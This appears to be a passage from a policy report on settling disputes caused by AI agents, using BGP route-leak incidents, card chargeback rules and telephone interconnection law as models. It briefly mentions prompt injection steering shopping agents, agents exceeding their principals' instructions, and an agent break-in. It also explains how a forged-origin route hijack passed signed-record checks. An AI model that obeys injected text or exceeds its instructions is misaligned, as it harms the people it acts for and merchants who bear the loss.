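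Filters meant to prevent bad announcements also delayed YouTube's correction. Ulevitch (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, noted that only the networks that exchanged traffic directly with YouTube seemed to have accepted its new /24, not the providers it paid for transit. A strict list of permitted address blocks can stop the rightful owner from reacting quickly.

PCCW ended the incident, although it had neither made the false announcement nor lost any traffic. It could do this because the false route reached the world through its network, which also meant it could have prevented the incident by checking the route when it arrived. CircleID says PCCW failed to make that check. PCCW's response was probably narrower than the complete disconnection of Pakistan Telecom that CircleID reports, because RIPE NCC's data show that other Pakistani networks' routes still passed through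 the connection.

### The Verizon leak, 24 June 2019

A small provider in Pennsylvania, DQE Communications, used software that split other networks' address blocks into smaller ones to steer traffic inside its own network. DQE passed these routes to a customer, the steel company Allegheny Technologies. Allegheny passed them to its other provider, Verizon, which announced them to the rest of the internet. Because routers prefer routes to smaller blocks, traffic for Amazon, Facebook and many others was directed toward Allegheny.

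The Register's *BGP super-blunder* reported that the leak involved more than 20,000 IP address blocks, about 2% of the internet. Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet* reported that Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, lost about 15% of its global traffic at the worst point.

Cloudflare's engineers tried to reach DQE and Verizon. DQE answered fairly quickly and worked with them by phone to stop sending the routes to Allegheny, which ended the leak. Verizon had not replied to emails or calls more than eight hours after the leak began. It later told The Register that some of its home internet customers had suffered an "intermittent disruption" and that its engineers had resolved it.

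Verizon could have prevented all of this by limiting how many routes it accepts from a customer. Missing filters mostly harm other companies, which may explain Verizon's failure better than the "sloppiness or laziness" that Cloudflare blamed. However, the leak also disrupted Verizon's own customers.

Other large networks protected themselves without Verizon's help. Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, used public routing data to date the leak from 10:34 to 12:39 UTC and to trace which networks had spread it. AT&T, NTT and Telia were not among them. The largest networks all connect to one another directly, so none of them needs to reach another through a third. These three rejected any route received from one of the largest networks if its path continued through another.

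Cloudflare caused a leak of its own on 22 January 2026. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes how the company's automation software removed a few lines from the configuration of a router in Miami, which left a rule that was far too permissive. The router began offering to carry traffic for Meta and other networks. Cloudflare's staff started investigating after 15 minutes and reversed the change after 25. The leak was short largely because the company that caused it also noticed it, so nobody had to find a contact at another company.

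### How engineers find one another

Every route carries the numbers of the networks it passed through, so an engineer who sees a bad route can usually tell which companies to call. The address registries publish contacts for each number, and many networks list their operations centres in PeeringDB, a shared database. In the early 2000s the non-profit Packet Clearing House set up a hotline, INOC-DBA, that let engineers reach a network's operations centre by dialling the network's number, without going through customer service.

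Operators use mailing lists to alert each other to incidents and compare evidence. During the Verizon leak, an engineer at the hosting company Interhost asked the North American operators' list whether Cloudflare was having problems, and Levy (2019) replied later that day with Cloudflare's account of what had happened.

Operators also use the lists to check accusations. In May 2026, someone accused a network of hijacking several Chinese carriers, in a thread titled *AS202734 hijacked multiple Chinese Carriers on May 16-17*. An engineer on the accused side began a reply with an insult. Another participant checked RIPE NCC's archive and found that the network had announced none of the carriers' address blocks in that period. The suspicious routes had appeared only on one monitoring website that received a direct feed from the network. The accuser had claimed to have full evidence, but anyone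 on the list could check the accusation against data that neither side controlled.

In 2014 a group of operators turned good practice into a voluntary code, Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS). Its four commitments are to filter false routes from customers, block traffic with forged sender addresses, keep contact details current, and publish the routes a network intends to announce so that others can check them. The code doesn't bind networks that don't join, and Verizon was not a member when it spread the 2019 leak.

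### What signed route records stop

Since about 2011, address holders have been able to publish a signed record of which network may announce their block of addresses and how small the announced pieces may be. The registry that allocated the addresses vouches for the signature. A network that receives an announcement can then class it as valid, invalid or, if no record exists, unknown. Networks that use the system normally reject only invalid routes, because rejecting unknown ones would cut off everyone who hasn't published a record.

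In 2024, the share of IPv4 routes with a signed record passed one half. In practice, less than half of the internet's routes are protected, because a record helps only where other networks check it. Protection also depends on how the holder fills in the record.

| | Cloudflare, 2019 | Hetzner, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed block | 104.26.0.0/20 | 162.55.0.0/16 |
| Network allowed to announce it | Cloudflare | Hetzner |
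| Smallest piece allowed | /20 | /24 |
| Unauthorised announcement | 104.26.0.0/21 | 162.55.80.0/24 |
| Network named as the origin | Cloudflare | Hetzner (forged) |
| Result of the check | Invalid | Valid |

In August 2026, attackers exploited the Hetzner record to reach customers of Softaculous, which makes server-management software and rents servers from Hetzner, a German hosting company. According to Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, the false route probably came from a network called NexonHost, through either a break-in or a customer who exploited weak security there. The attackers put Hetzner's number at the far end of the path, as though NexonHost were passing on Hetzner's route. Since the record also allowed pieces as small as a /24, the announcement passed the check.

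Virtualizor's *Security Incident*, the victim's account, dates the start of the hijack to 20:57 UTC on 28 August. The attackers then obtained a genuine security certificate for Softaculous's websites. The issuer, Let's Encrypt, connects to a site to check that the applicant controls it, and the hijack diverted that connection too. The attackers used the certificate to deliver a malicious update of Softaculous's Virtualizor software to a small number of servers.

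Softaculous could not correct the route itself because the addresses belonged to Hetzner, so it reported the hijack and escalated repeatedly. At 08:40 the next morning, the false route was preferred in 211 of the 368 networks that feed RIPE NCC's archive. Hetzner announced the /24 directly at about 08:50, almost twelve hours after the hijack began. By 09:00 the false route was preferred in none of those networks, probably because the real path was shorter than the false one, which had extra networks in it.

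Hetzner's correction disappeared from the archive that afternoon. The hijack resumed at around 20:00 and lasted another ten hours. NexonHost's provider, Zet.net, could have rejected the false route at the start with an ordinary customer filter, because neither network's published customer list included Hetzner.

A stricter record that allowed nothing smaller than a /16 would have made the false /24 invalid. But it would also have made Hetzner's own correction invalid until Hetzner signed a new record. That delay would have slowed Hetzner's defence, as filtering did with YouTube's announcement.

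BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) documents a longer series of forged paths. In June and early July, two networks announced 13 small blocks that belonged to Chinese carriers, none of which had a signed record. From 19 July, one of the two networks left the carriers' own announcements intact and inserted itself into the path as their provider. On 1 August this affected 1,294 of China Mobile's blocks. The forged paths continued until mid-October, but BGPKIT at first dated the end of the campaign to 7 July because it had searched only for false origins.

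A newer kind of signed record, called ASPA, lists the providers a network uses, so that other networks can reject paths through any provider not on the list. Levy described it as work in progress in 2019. In January 2026, Herdes and Strickx still described its adoption as a long-term goal.

### Why there is no judge

In 2019 a group of network engineers proposed a policy that would have made deliberate hijacking a breach of RIPE NCC's rules. The registry published it as proposal 2019-03, *Resource Hijacking is a RIPE Policy Violation* (2019). Supporters put similar proposals to the registries for Latin America, Africa and North America, according to PTNOG's *The Anti Hijacking Policy Proposal* (2019).

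Under the final version, a network harmed by a hijack could report it to RIPE NCC, which would pick at least three outside experts at random and keep their names secret. The experts would examine the public routing data and the accused network's reply, and decide within six weeks whether the hijack was deliberate. The accused could object and then appeal to a second panel. The case would fail unless every expert at both stages agreed. A network that hijacked addresses repeatedly could lose its membership and its own addresses.

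The supporters argued that a registry exists to record who holds which addresses, and that tolerating members who ignore this defeats its purpose. They thought signed records were too rare to solve the problem, and that the public archives were good enough to show who had done what. Opponents answered that the registry was not the "Routing Police", that a panel might punish an honest mistake, and that accused networks might sue.

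RIPE NCC identified practical problems in its own analysis. A public monitoring site had listed about 400 possible hijacks involving networks in its region in six months, which could mean two reports a day. RIPE NCC expected to find clear evidence of intent in only a limited number of them. Punishment would also come weeks after traffic had returned to normal. A case that went through every objection and appeal could take more than four months, while the whole YouTube incident lasted a little over two hours.

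Owen (2019), objecting on the African registry's mailing list, added that registry members commit few of the world's hijacks, though Europe might be an exception. Expulsion would not affect hijackers who are not members.

The proposal changed in response to fears of unfair verdicts. According to the RIPE NCC archive, the first version provided for a single expert on appeal and left the final ruling to the registry's executive board. The revised version instead required larger panels and unanimous decisions, which made wrongful punishment less likely but also made the process slower and more expensive. The board still objected, warning of "unacceptable liability risks" and saying it was unlikely to be able to implement the policy even if the community accepted it.

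*2019-03 Policy Proposal Withdrawn (Resource Hijacking is a RIPE Policy Violation)* (Schmidt, 2019) announced that the proposal was withdrawn on 2 October 2019 because its proposers could not resolve the liability problem. One subscriber replied that hijackers were already causing millions of dollars' worth of damage through the registry's infrastructure. The complaint is fair, but the victims bear those losses, whereas the registry itself could be sued over a wrong verdict. Any industry body that considered judging AI agents would face the same imbalance, unless a law protected it or the companies agreed in advance not to sue.

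### What would work for agents

A contact registry is the easiest part to copy. Published emergency contacts would have given OpenAI and Hugging Face a more direct way to connect their investigations. But the registry works in routing because each route carries the numbers needed to look up a contact, whereas a website attacked by an agent may see only the address of a rented server. Agents would need to carry an identifier, and developers have reason to avoid adding one while sites such as Amazon use identifiers to block agents. A listed contact also doesn't guarantee an answer, as Cloudflare found with Verizon.

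Filtering by intermediaries would also help. Cloud companies, marketplaces and payment firms can refuse an agent's requests without first proving who is to blame, much as PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's false route. But that route depended on PCCW, while an agent has no fixed provider that all its actions must pass through. If one cloud company closes its account, the agent may be able to continue from another. The closest equivalent to PCCW is the company that hosts the agent's model, because the agent can't plan its next step without calling the model. That company can cut the agent off if someone tells it which customer's agent to stop. If the agent's operator runs an open-weight model itself, no outside host can do this.

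Signed identity has the same limits for agents as for routes. It can show which company an agent belongs to, but not that the company approved a particular action. Overly broad permissions are another weakness. Hetzner's record allowed it to announce far smaller address blocks than it normally did, and the purchasing agent in the server example had a spending limit twice what its owner intended. Whoever issues the identities also has to check the applicants. Spamhaus' *The NTT network that isn't NTT* describes a network that posed as the Japanese telecoms company NTT while hijacking unused addresses from Siemens and others.

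The analogy is weakest when it comes to recognising a wrongful act. In routing, a registry records who holds each address, so a computer can check many announcements against that record before accepting them. No such record exists for most of what agents do. A large order, a price cut or a deleted file may be what the principal wanted, and the instructions that would show this are private. Route announcements are also public, so strangers could check the accusation made against the network in May. Agents' messages and logs belong to the companies involved, which have good reasons to keep customers' data out of a public archive.

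Routing engineers can also undo most of the harm by withdrawing the false route, after which traffic returns to normal within minutes. The Softaculous hijack was an exception, because the malicious updates stayed on customers' servers after the route was gone. Many harmful acts by agents would also have lasting effects, since blocking the agent doesn't restore a deleted database or reverse a payment. Someone then has to bear the loss, and the routing system has no procedure for deciding who.

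## How card networks settle disputed payments, including purchases by agents

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have a procedure for deciding who bears the loss from a disputed payment. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. The procedure works even though the buyer's bank and the seller usually have no contract with each other. It also covers purchases by AI agents, but the networks wrote most of the rules for human buyers.

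### Five parties and four contracts

A card payment involves the cardholder, the merchant, the cardholder's bank (the issuer), the merchant's bank (the acquirer), and the network that connects the two banks. When a traveller pays a hotel by card, the hotel passes the card details to its acquirer, which asks the issuer, through the network, to approve the payment. The acquirer then claims the money from the issuer, usually within a day.

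The traveller has a contract with the issuer, the hotel has one with the acquirer, and each bank has one with the network. Visa says its rules govern the financial institutions in its system, and it refers merchants to their agreement with their acquirer. The issuer has no contract with the hotel, but a loss can still pass between them because the network takes the money from the acquirer, which recovers it from the hotel.

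The loser therefore has little chance to refuse to pay. The acquirer can deduct the amount from the hotel's future card takings, so nobody has to sue for it. If the hotel has gone bankrupt, the acquirer normally bears the loss, which gives it a reason to check merchants before accepting them.

### From complaint to ruling

A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment under the network's rules. Only the issuer, the cardholder's bank, can start one, so the cardholder has to persuade it first. The issuer then picks a reason code, a number that identifies the type of complaint. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) sorts the codes into four groups: fraud, missing approval from the issuer, processing errors, and cardholder disputes such as defective goods. Code 4837, for purchases the cardholder did not authorise, made up 41% of Mastercard chargebacks in 2024, according to the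 acquirer Elavon's guide *Chargeback reason codes*.

The table follows a Mastercard dispute. Most of the time limits come from Mastercard's guide, but the limits for the first claim come from Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Time Limit*, and the issuer's 45 days come from its *Mastercard Chargeback Arbitration*.

| Stage | Time limit | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer files a chargeback | Usually 120 days from the purchase, or 90 for missing approvals and processing errors | Mastercard moves it from the acquirer to the issuer |
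| The acquirer sends the merchant's evidence | The acquirer sets the merchant's own deadline | Mastercard moves it back to the acquirer |
| The issuer contests the evidence (pre-arbitration) | 45 days for the issuer to file, 30 for the acquirer to answer | It goes to the issuer if the acquirer accepts or does not answer |
| The issuer asks Mastercard to rule (arbitration) | 10 days for the acquirer to answer | It stays with the acquirer until the ruling |
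| Mastercard rules | After the acquirer's answer or the 10 days | Mastercard charges the loser and adds fees |
| The loser appeals to Mastercard | 45 days from the ruling | It moves again only if Mastercard changes its mind |

Mastercard can move the disputed money twice before anyone rules on the case. The issuer usually also gives the cardholder a provisional refund, which it takes back if the merchant wins. Either the issuer or the merchant's bank can end the dispute before the ruling by accepting the loss.

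Failing to answer can be expensive. Verizon faced no penalty for ignoring Cloudflare's calls during the 2019 routing leak, but an acquirer that ignores a pre-arbitration case for 30 days automatically pays. (Pre-arbitration is mandatory for most complaints about goods and services, but ChargebackStop, which sells chargeback software, explains that the issuer can skip it in fraud cases.)

Mastercard's own dispute team decides the case from the documents. It considers the merits and whether each bank followed the procedure, so a bank could lose a good case through procedural mistakes. The adjustment can include filing fees and charges for technical violations as well as the disputed amount.

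After the merchant's reply, the two banks can take 85 days or more before Mastercard rules. Merchants often have much less time to reply. TDO's notice *Visa Dispute Response for U.S. & Canada offices* gives practices that take card payments nine days to answer a Visa dispute, down from 18 before July 2025. Visa also charges more for late answers, according to Chargebacks911's *Visa Rule Changes*.

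Some disputes fit none of the reason codes. If a bank, including an acquirer, has lost money because another bank broke a Mastercard rule, it can file what Mastercard calls a compliance case, which follows similar steps. The network can use these cases to handle new kinds of loss, but only if somebody has broken an existing rule.

### Losses assigned in advance

For some kinds of fraud, the networks decide in advance who pays. The best-known example is the liability shift. If a thief uses a stolen card number online, the merchant normally bears the loss. But if the issuer has checked the buyer's identity through 3-D Secure, using a method such as a fingerprint or one-time code, the issuer generally bears it. Nobody has to prove that anyone was careless. The rule gives merchants a reason to use the check and issuers a reason to make it a good one.

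Agents tend to fail the card issuer's check on the buyer. FBT Gibbons explains that the issuer's software examines up to 150 details about the buyer's device and behaviour. An agent runs in a data centre and doesn't type or touch a screen, so the software requires proof that a person is present. The payment fails because the agent has no finger to scan and cannot receive a text message.

The card networks now also offer substitute card numbers, or tokens, each tied to a particular agent. When an agent has authenticated properly with such a token, the issuer generally carries the risk of fraud, according to the payment processor Worldpay. That covers a thief who impersonates the agent, but not a genuine agent that buys the wrong thing, because that isn't fraud. Worldpay says no liability shift has yet been designed for agents.

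The networks also penalise merchants that attract too many disputes. Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments* (2026) lists the thresholds. In most regions, Visa flags a merchant when fraud reports and disputes reach both 1,500 in a month and 1.5% of its sales made without a physical card. Mastercard's lower threshold is 100 chargebacks and 1.5% of transactions, two months in a row. Visa introduced new fees for its programme in October 2025, according to PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide*.

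Neither network makes an exception for orders placed by agents, so one badly designed shopping agent with many users could help push a merchant over the limit. If the merchant refunds an order before the customer goes to the bank, the order isn't counted. Merchants therefore have a reason to refund doubtful claims even when they would probably win the dispute.

### A $250 room in the wrong Portland

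Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel room in Portland for Saturday night and spend no more than $250. The traveller means Portland, Oregon. The agent books a non-refundable $250 room in Portland, Maine, on the other side of the country, and pays with the traveller's Visa card. The hotel refuses to refund the money, so the traveller disputes the charge with their bank.

The bank needs a reason code that fits. It could claim that the room was not as described, which is code 13.3 at Visa and 4853 at Mastercard, but the hotel described a room in Maine and has one ready. It could also claim that the hotel failed to refund a cancelled booking, but this booking allowed no refund. That leaves the codes for purchases the cardholder did not authorise, 10.4 at Visa and 4837 at Mastercard.

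Suppose a traveller chooses an agent, gives it a card and tells it to book a room in Portland, and the agent books one in the wrong Portland. Under the rules Visa introduced in April 2026, as the software company TinyFish quotes them, the cardholder is responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". People who make this mistake themselves have no right to a chargeback, so on a plain reading the traveller doesn't either. But the rules also require defined payment instructions, which gives the traveller an argument if the agent broke the instructions they approved.

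| What happened | Did the traveller authorise the purchase? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller approved a final screen that showed "Portland, Maine" | Yes | The traveller pays |
| The traveller wrote "Portland" and the agent picked one | Probably, because Maine fits the instruction | The traveller pays |
| The traveller wrote "Portland, Oregon" and the agent booked Maine anyway | The traveller authorised the agent, but arguably not this booking | Unsettled, though Visa's wording favours the hotel |
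| A thief took over the agent | No | The traveller gets a refund, and the hotel or the issuer pays, depending on authentication |

The trade newsletter Nilson Report (2026) noted that in April 2026 the cardholder normally still approved the payment separately, but it expected fully autonomous purchases soon. As separate approval disappears, more disputes will look like the unsettled case. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gears Up to Lead the Agentic AI Commerce Revolution*, a Visa executive wondered how a dispute would work if a customer asked for a blue bag and the agent bought a black one.

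The agent's developer does not appear in any of these results. It may be the only company that could have prevented the mistake, but the issuer cannot file a chargeback against it, and neither can the hotel. Chargeflow found no network rule that makes the company behind the agent pay for its errors. The traveller would have to claim against the developer separately, under the developer's terms of service or general law. (If the developer sold the room itself and appeared on the card statement as the seller, it would be the merchant in the dispute.)

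The hotel may still decide to refund the payment. Chargeflow cites research that puts a US merchant's operating costs at about $128 per chargeback, not counting lost goods. If that figure held here, the hotel would lose $378 if it contested the chargeback and lost. An early refund costs at most $250, and less if the hotel can sell the room to someone else.

American Express plans to handle such mistakes differently. *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that the company announced in April 2026 that it would pay when agents make mistakes. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* cover purchases that differ from the instruction the cardholder approved. The agent must be registered with American Express and must send it that instruction, and the customer must first try to return the purchase where possible. The traveller would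 probably get the $250 back if the recorded instruction said "Portland, Oregon", but the booking would match an instruction that said only "Portland".

The terms also allow American Express to reject claims about subjective wishes. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error* gives an example of a covered error in which an agent is asked for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and books one beside a busy street. That example may overstate the coverage, since "quiet" is much harder to verify than the name of a state.

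### What a signed mandate can prove

It may be hard to establish months later whether the traveller wrote "Oregon", because the conversation is on the developer's servers. A mandate is meant to solve this problem. It is a signed digital record of what a principal authorised an agent to do or buy. Google announced the best-known format, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025.

The original version of AP2 used three mandates. For the hotel booking, they would work roughly like this:

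- The intent mandate records the request: one night in Portland, Oregon, on Saturday, for no more than $250.
- The cart mandate records the actual booking, with the hotel's address, the date and the price.
- The payment mandate links the approved booking to the card payment.

According to Chargeflow, the 2026 version ties checkout and payment mandates to the approved cart. Changing a signed record invalidates its signature, so a bank can check that nobody added "Oregon" afterwards. Software could also compare the request with the booking before paying, and stop the purchase because Maine and Oregon don't match. FBT Gibbons adds that the mandates help against prompt injection, in which hidden text on a website changes what an agent does.

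A mandate proves what the traveller signed, which may not be what the traveller meant. A mandate that gives only "Portland" as the destination helps the hotel. An overly broad mandate has the same weakness as Hetzner's route record. If the agent can sign on the traveller's behalf, the signature is poor evidence that the traveller saw the mandate.

The people deciding the dispute also need to see the mandate. Chargeflow reports that most records of consent do not reach merchants automatically. TinyFish looked through the public dispute guides of Visa and Mastercard and found no field for a mandate's contents and no reason code for agents. It also points out that no published category of evidence covers whether a purchase was what the buyer meant.

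### The networks' changes in 2025 and 2026

The networks have mostly worked on identifying which agent made a purchase. Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which gives registered agents their own tokens, in April 2025. Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol. According to FBT Gibbons, the protocol uses three signatures: one shows that Visa has approved the agent, another links the agent to a customer, and the third protects the payment details. In May 2026, Google and Mastercard gave AP2 and a related Mastercard format, Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

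Visa's formal rules on agents' purchases go further than Mastercard's. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's new framework to 18 April 2026. The framework requires companies that handle agents' payments to verify identity and keep order confirmations for 120 days, the usual time limit for a dispute. FBT Gibbons found nothing about agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules as of April. A Mastercard dispute over the Portland booking would therefore depend on rules that divide purchases into those a cardholder makes and those a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, and a booking for a hotel the agent picked itself fits neither group.

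On 24 October 2026, Visa made it easier for merchants to defeat claims of fraud. A merchant can win such a case by showing two earlier purchases that the cardholder never disputed and that share identifying details with the disputed one. One of those details must be the internet address or the device, a requirement that worked badly for agents because their orders may come from their developer's servers. Visa now also counts earlier purchases from other merchants, and Chargeflow reports that an account with the agent's payment provider can serve as an identifying detail.

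Merchants' software has begun to catch up. Since March 2026, merchants using Shopify's payment service have been able to read the bank's reasons for a chargeback when the bank supplies them (Shopify, *Issuer memos now available for disputes*, 2026). On 25 November, Shopify began providing more evidence for contesting chargebacks on agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on 13 November, according to Chargeflow.

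Most of these changes help a merchant show that the customer used an agent. They are less help to a customer who admits using the agent but complains that it disobeyed.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Wells Fargo updated its terms in November 2026 to say that customers are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). At a banking conference the same month, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports this argument and notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised.

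US law also gives credit and debit cards different protection. The main federal rule for debit cards, Regulation E, protects consumers when someone else makes a payment without "actual authority". FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that is told to buy a replacement filter but buys the wrong one at double the price. Because the consumer gave the agent access to the account, the payment may count as authorised and the protection may not apply. No regulator has settled the question. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections murky.

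A group of global banks, including NatWest, warned of safety risks from shopping agents in September 2026 and published principles for these agents. The banks also said that consumers are unsure whether agents are on their side, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers think the growing use of agents in financial transactions could lead to lawsuits.

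Banks also have a technical reason to worry about purchases by agents. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, explains that payment systems always produce the same result from the same input, and that fraud controls and legal certainty depend on this. Two agents given the same instruction might act differently, for example by booking trips to different cities called Portland.

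The attorney's position is strongest when the traveller wrote "Oregon" in the mandate and the agent booked a hotel in Maine. The traveller's instruction was clear, the hotel had no reason to doubt the booking unless it had received the mandate, and the developer can correct the agent and spread the cost of its mistakes over all its users. The position is weaker when the traveller wrote only "Portland", although a well-designed agent would have asked which one.

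A network could make developers pay for such errors by requiring them to accept chargebacks before it registers their agents. Developers would have a reason to agree, because their agents need the network's approval to use its tokens. But the network might lose business to payment methods with looser requirements for developers, and neither Visa nor Mastercard has announced such a rule.

### False claims, merchants' costs and the network's interests

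Merchants complain that customers can deny purchases they made and get their money back before the merchant can respond. Visa (2026) agrees this is a serious problem, and blames fraudulent disputes and inefficient administration for billions of dollars in avoidable costs. The main safeguard is the merchant's right to respond with evidence, which Visa strengthened in October.

Agents will make false claims harder to recognise. A customer whose agent reorders printer ink may forget giving the instruction and not recognise the charge. Chargeflow, which sells its services to merchants, recommends confirmation messages that name the agent. These should prevent some honest mistakes, but they won't stop someone who is lying.

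*Chargebacks* (Apgar, 2026), a study sponsored by Mastercard, found that $34 billion in disputed payments was charged back to merchants in 2025. Much of that money presumably went to customers with good claims, so the figure does not measure unfairness. But small disputes are wasteful even when the merchant wins. The average US chargeback is $110, according to Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback in 2025?*, which is less than the $128 in operating costs reported in the other study.

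Defenders of the system usually reply that merchants benefit too, because customers will pay an unfamiliar shop if they can get their money back. Merchants can also reduce disputes by describing their goods accurately and delivering them on time. This reply is less convincing for agents' mistakes, because the hotel in Maine cannot improve the agent.

The network is also not a neutral judge. Mastercard writes the rules, decides the cases, charges fees for them and hears the appeals. Visa sells dispute tools to issuers, acquirers and merchants. This matters little in a single case, because both banks are the network's customers and it would gain almost nothing by favouring either one in a $250 dispute. The cardholder may also have rights under consumer law that a network's ruling cannot remove.

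The conflict of interest matters more when the network writes the rules. Visa wants agents to pay with its cards, and its *Security and Trust* lists OpenAI, Perplexity, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral as partners. Visa's rules make cardholders responsible for their agents and give issuers no chargeback against developers. There is no evidence that the partnerships influenced these rules, and the law has long held people responsible for the acts of agents they appoint. Still, the AI companies have a closer relationship with Visa than the traveller or the hotel does.

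### Conflicts without a card payment

A chargeback works because the loss is money, which the network can move back. It would not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved no payment, and it could not restore a deleted file.

Agents do not always pay by card. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets them pay websites automatically in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the value of the dollar. FBT Gibbons explains that these payments settle instantly and that neither the buyer nor the seller has a right to reverse them. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze their tokens, but they usually do so only when a court or the police ask. An agent that looks for the cheapest way to pay could therefore give up its principal's right to dispute the purchase, and the principal might not notice until something went wrong.

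The procedure also needs rules that everyone has accepted in advance, either directly or through a bank. Amazon and Perplexity had no such rules. Customers could pay Amazon by card when Comet placed an order, but the two companies were fighting over access to the store, which is not a card dispute. If the company in the server example had paid with a corporate card, its bank might have provisionally recovered the $20,000. The banks would then have argued about whether the company had authorised the purchase, without involving the agent's developer.

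A marketplace could build a similar system by requiring every operator to leave a deposit and agree to accept its rulings before sending in an agent. It could then compensate the injured party without waiting for the other party to agree, though only up to the amount of the deposit.

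## Telephone interconnection law, internet peering disputes and contracts between agent operators

A marketplace that takes deposits and rules on disputes can help only the agents it lets in, and Amazon refused Perplexity's agent. Telephone companies had the same problem long before. A new network is of little use unless its customers can call people on the established one, whose owner may prefer to keep them out. A 1996 US law requires the established company to connect and provides an arbitrator if the two cannot agree on terms. Companies that carry internet traffic have no such arbitrator, and one of their disputes has lasted more than fifteen years.

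### Why the larger network may refuse

Suppose a town has 10,000 telephones, 9,500 on an old network and 500 on a new one. If the networks don't connect, the old network's customers can't call 5% of the town's telephones, and the new network's customers can't call 95%. Both groups are worse off, but only the new network's customers have a strong reason to switch. The old company may gain more from the customers who switch than it loses from the missing calls.

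If each network had 5,000 telephones, both groups of customers would lose half their calls and neither company could be confident of winning the other's customers. A company is therefore most tempted to refuse a connection when it is much larger than the other. A large online store that refuses a small developer's agent loses a few sales, while the developer may lose the main reason anyone would use the agent.

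### The duty to connect

Section 251 of the Communications Act (*Interconnection*, 2011) requires every telecommunications carrier to connect with the others, directly or through a third network. It puts heavier duties on incumbents, the local telephone companies that already served an area when the law took effect. An incumbent must connect any carrier that asks, at any technically feasible point in its network. The connection must be at least as good as the one the incumbent gives itself, and its terms must be "just, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory". Both companies must negotiate in good faith. Small rural companies are exempt from these heavier duties until a state regulator finds, among other things, that a particular request would not unduly burden them.

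Section 252 of the U.S. Code sets the timetable. The state commission in the table is the state's utility regulator.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The incumbent receives the request. From now on, either company can ask the state commission to mediate |
| Days 135 to 160 | Either company can ask the commission to arbitrate whatever they have not agreed |
| 25 days after the commission receives the petition | Deadline for the other company's response |
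| Nine months after the request | Deadline for the commission to decide every open issue |
| 30 days after the companies submit the arbitrated agreement | The agreement takes effect if the commission has not approved or rejected it |
| 10 days after approval | Deadline for the commission to publish the agreement |

The companies get four and a half months to negotiate before either can force a decision by petitioning the commission. A company that waits until day 160 to petition leaves the commission only about sixteen weeks to decide, so the petition has to include the open issues, each side's position on them and any issues already settled. The commission can rule only on the issues the companies raise. It can demand information from both, and if one of them stalls, it can decide on the best information it has.

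The law also controls the price of connection, since an incumbent could otherwise agree to connect and then charge more than any newcomer could pay. The price must reflect the cost of providing the connection, though it can include a reasonable profit.

A company that dislikes a state commission's decision can challenge it only in federal court. If a commission fails to act, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must take over within 90 days of learning of the failure. The FCC has not resolved these disputes quickly. Virginia's commission declined to arbitrate under the federal law, so the FCC took over in early 2001, but its staff did not set the prices until August 2003. Getting the FCC to take over is also hard. In July 2009 a small carrier, UTEX, asked the FCC to take its disputes with AT&T away from the Texas commission, and the FCC (2009) refused.

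The most useful provision for small companies may be the right to adopt another carrier's terms. Once a commission has approved an agreement, the incumbent must offer the same connection on the same terms to any other carrier that asks, so a newcomer that cannot afford an arbitration can use terms that another carrier obtained through one. Since 2004, the FCC has required newcomers to adopt the whole agreement rather than pick individual clauses. But the right to adopt also gives the incumbent a reason to fight harder over the first agreement, because it must offer any concession to every other carrier too.

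### How well the law worked

The timetable covered disputes between two companies, but the incumbents also fought over the rules themselves. According to Channel Partners, a trade publication, incumbents and several state commissions argued that the FCC had no jurisdiction over parts of local competition. A federal appeals court struck down key parts of the FCC's rules in 1997, and in January 1999 the Supreme Court restored much of what the lower court had struck down. The FCC's pricing method went back to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 2002, six years after Congress passed the law. *FCC v. Iowa Utilities Board*, the Justice Department's petition to the Supreme Court in the first of these fights, lists long-distance companies, cable companies and regulators from Iowa to Massachusetts among the parties.

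The FCC regularly accused the incumbents of using lawsuits to slow competition. *The FCC's Implementation of the 1996 Act*, a law review article, responds that if the lawsuits did slow it, the FCC shares the blame because it lost on many issues. Both explanations can be true, since a company with nearly the whole market profits from every month of delay, and a badly drafted rule gives it grounds to sue.

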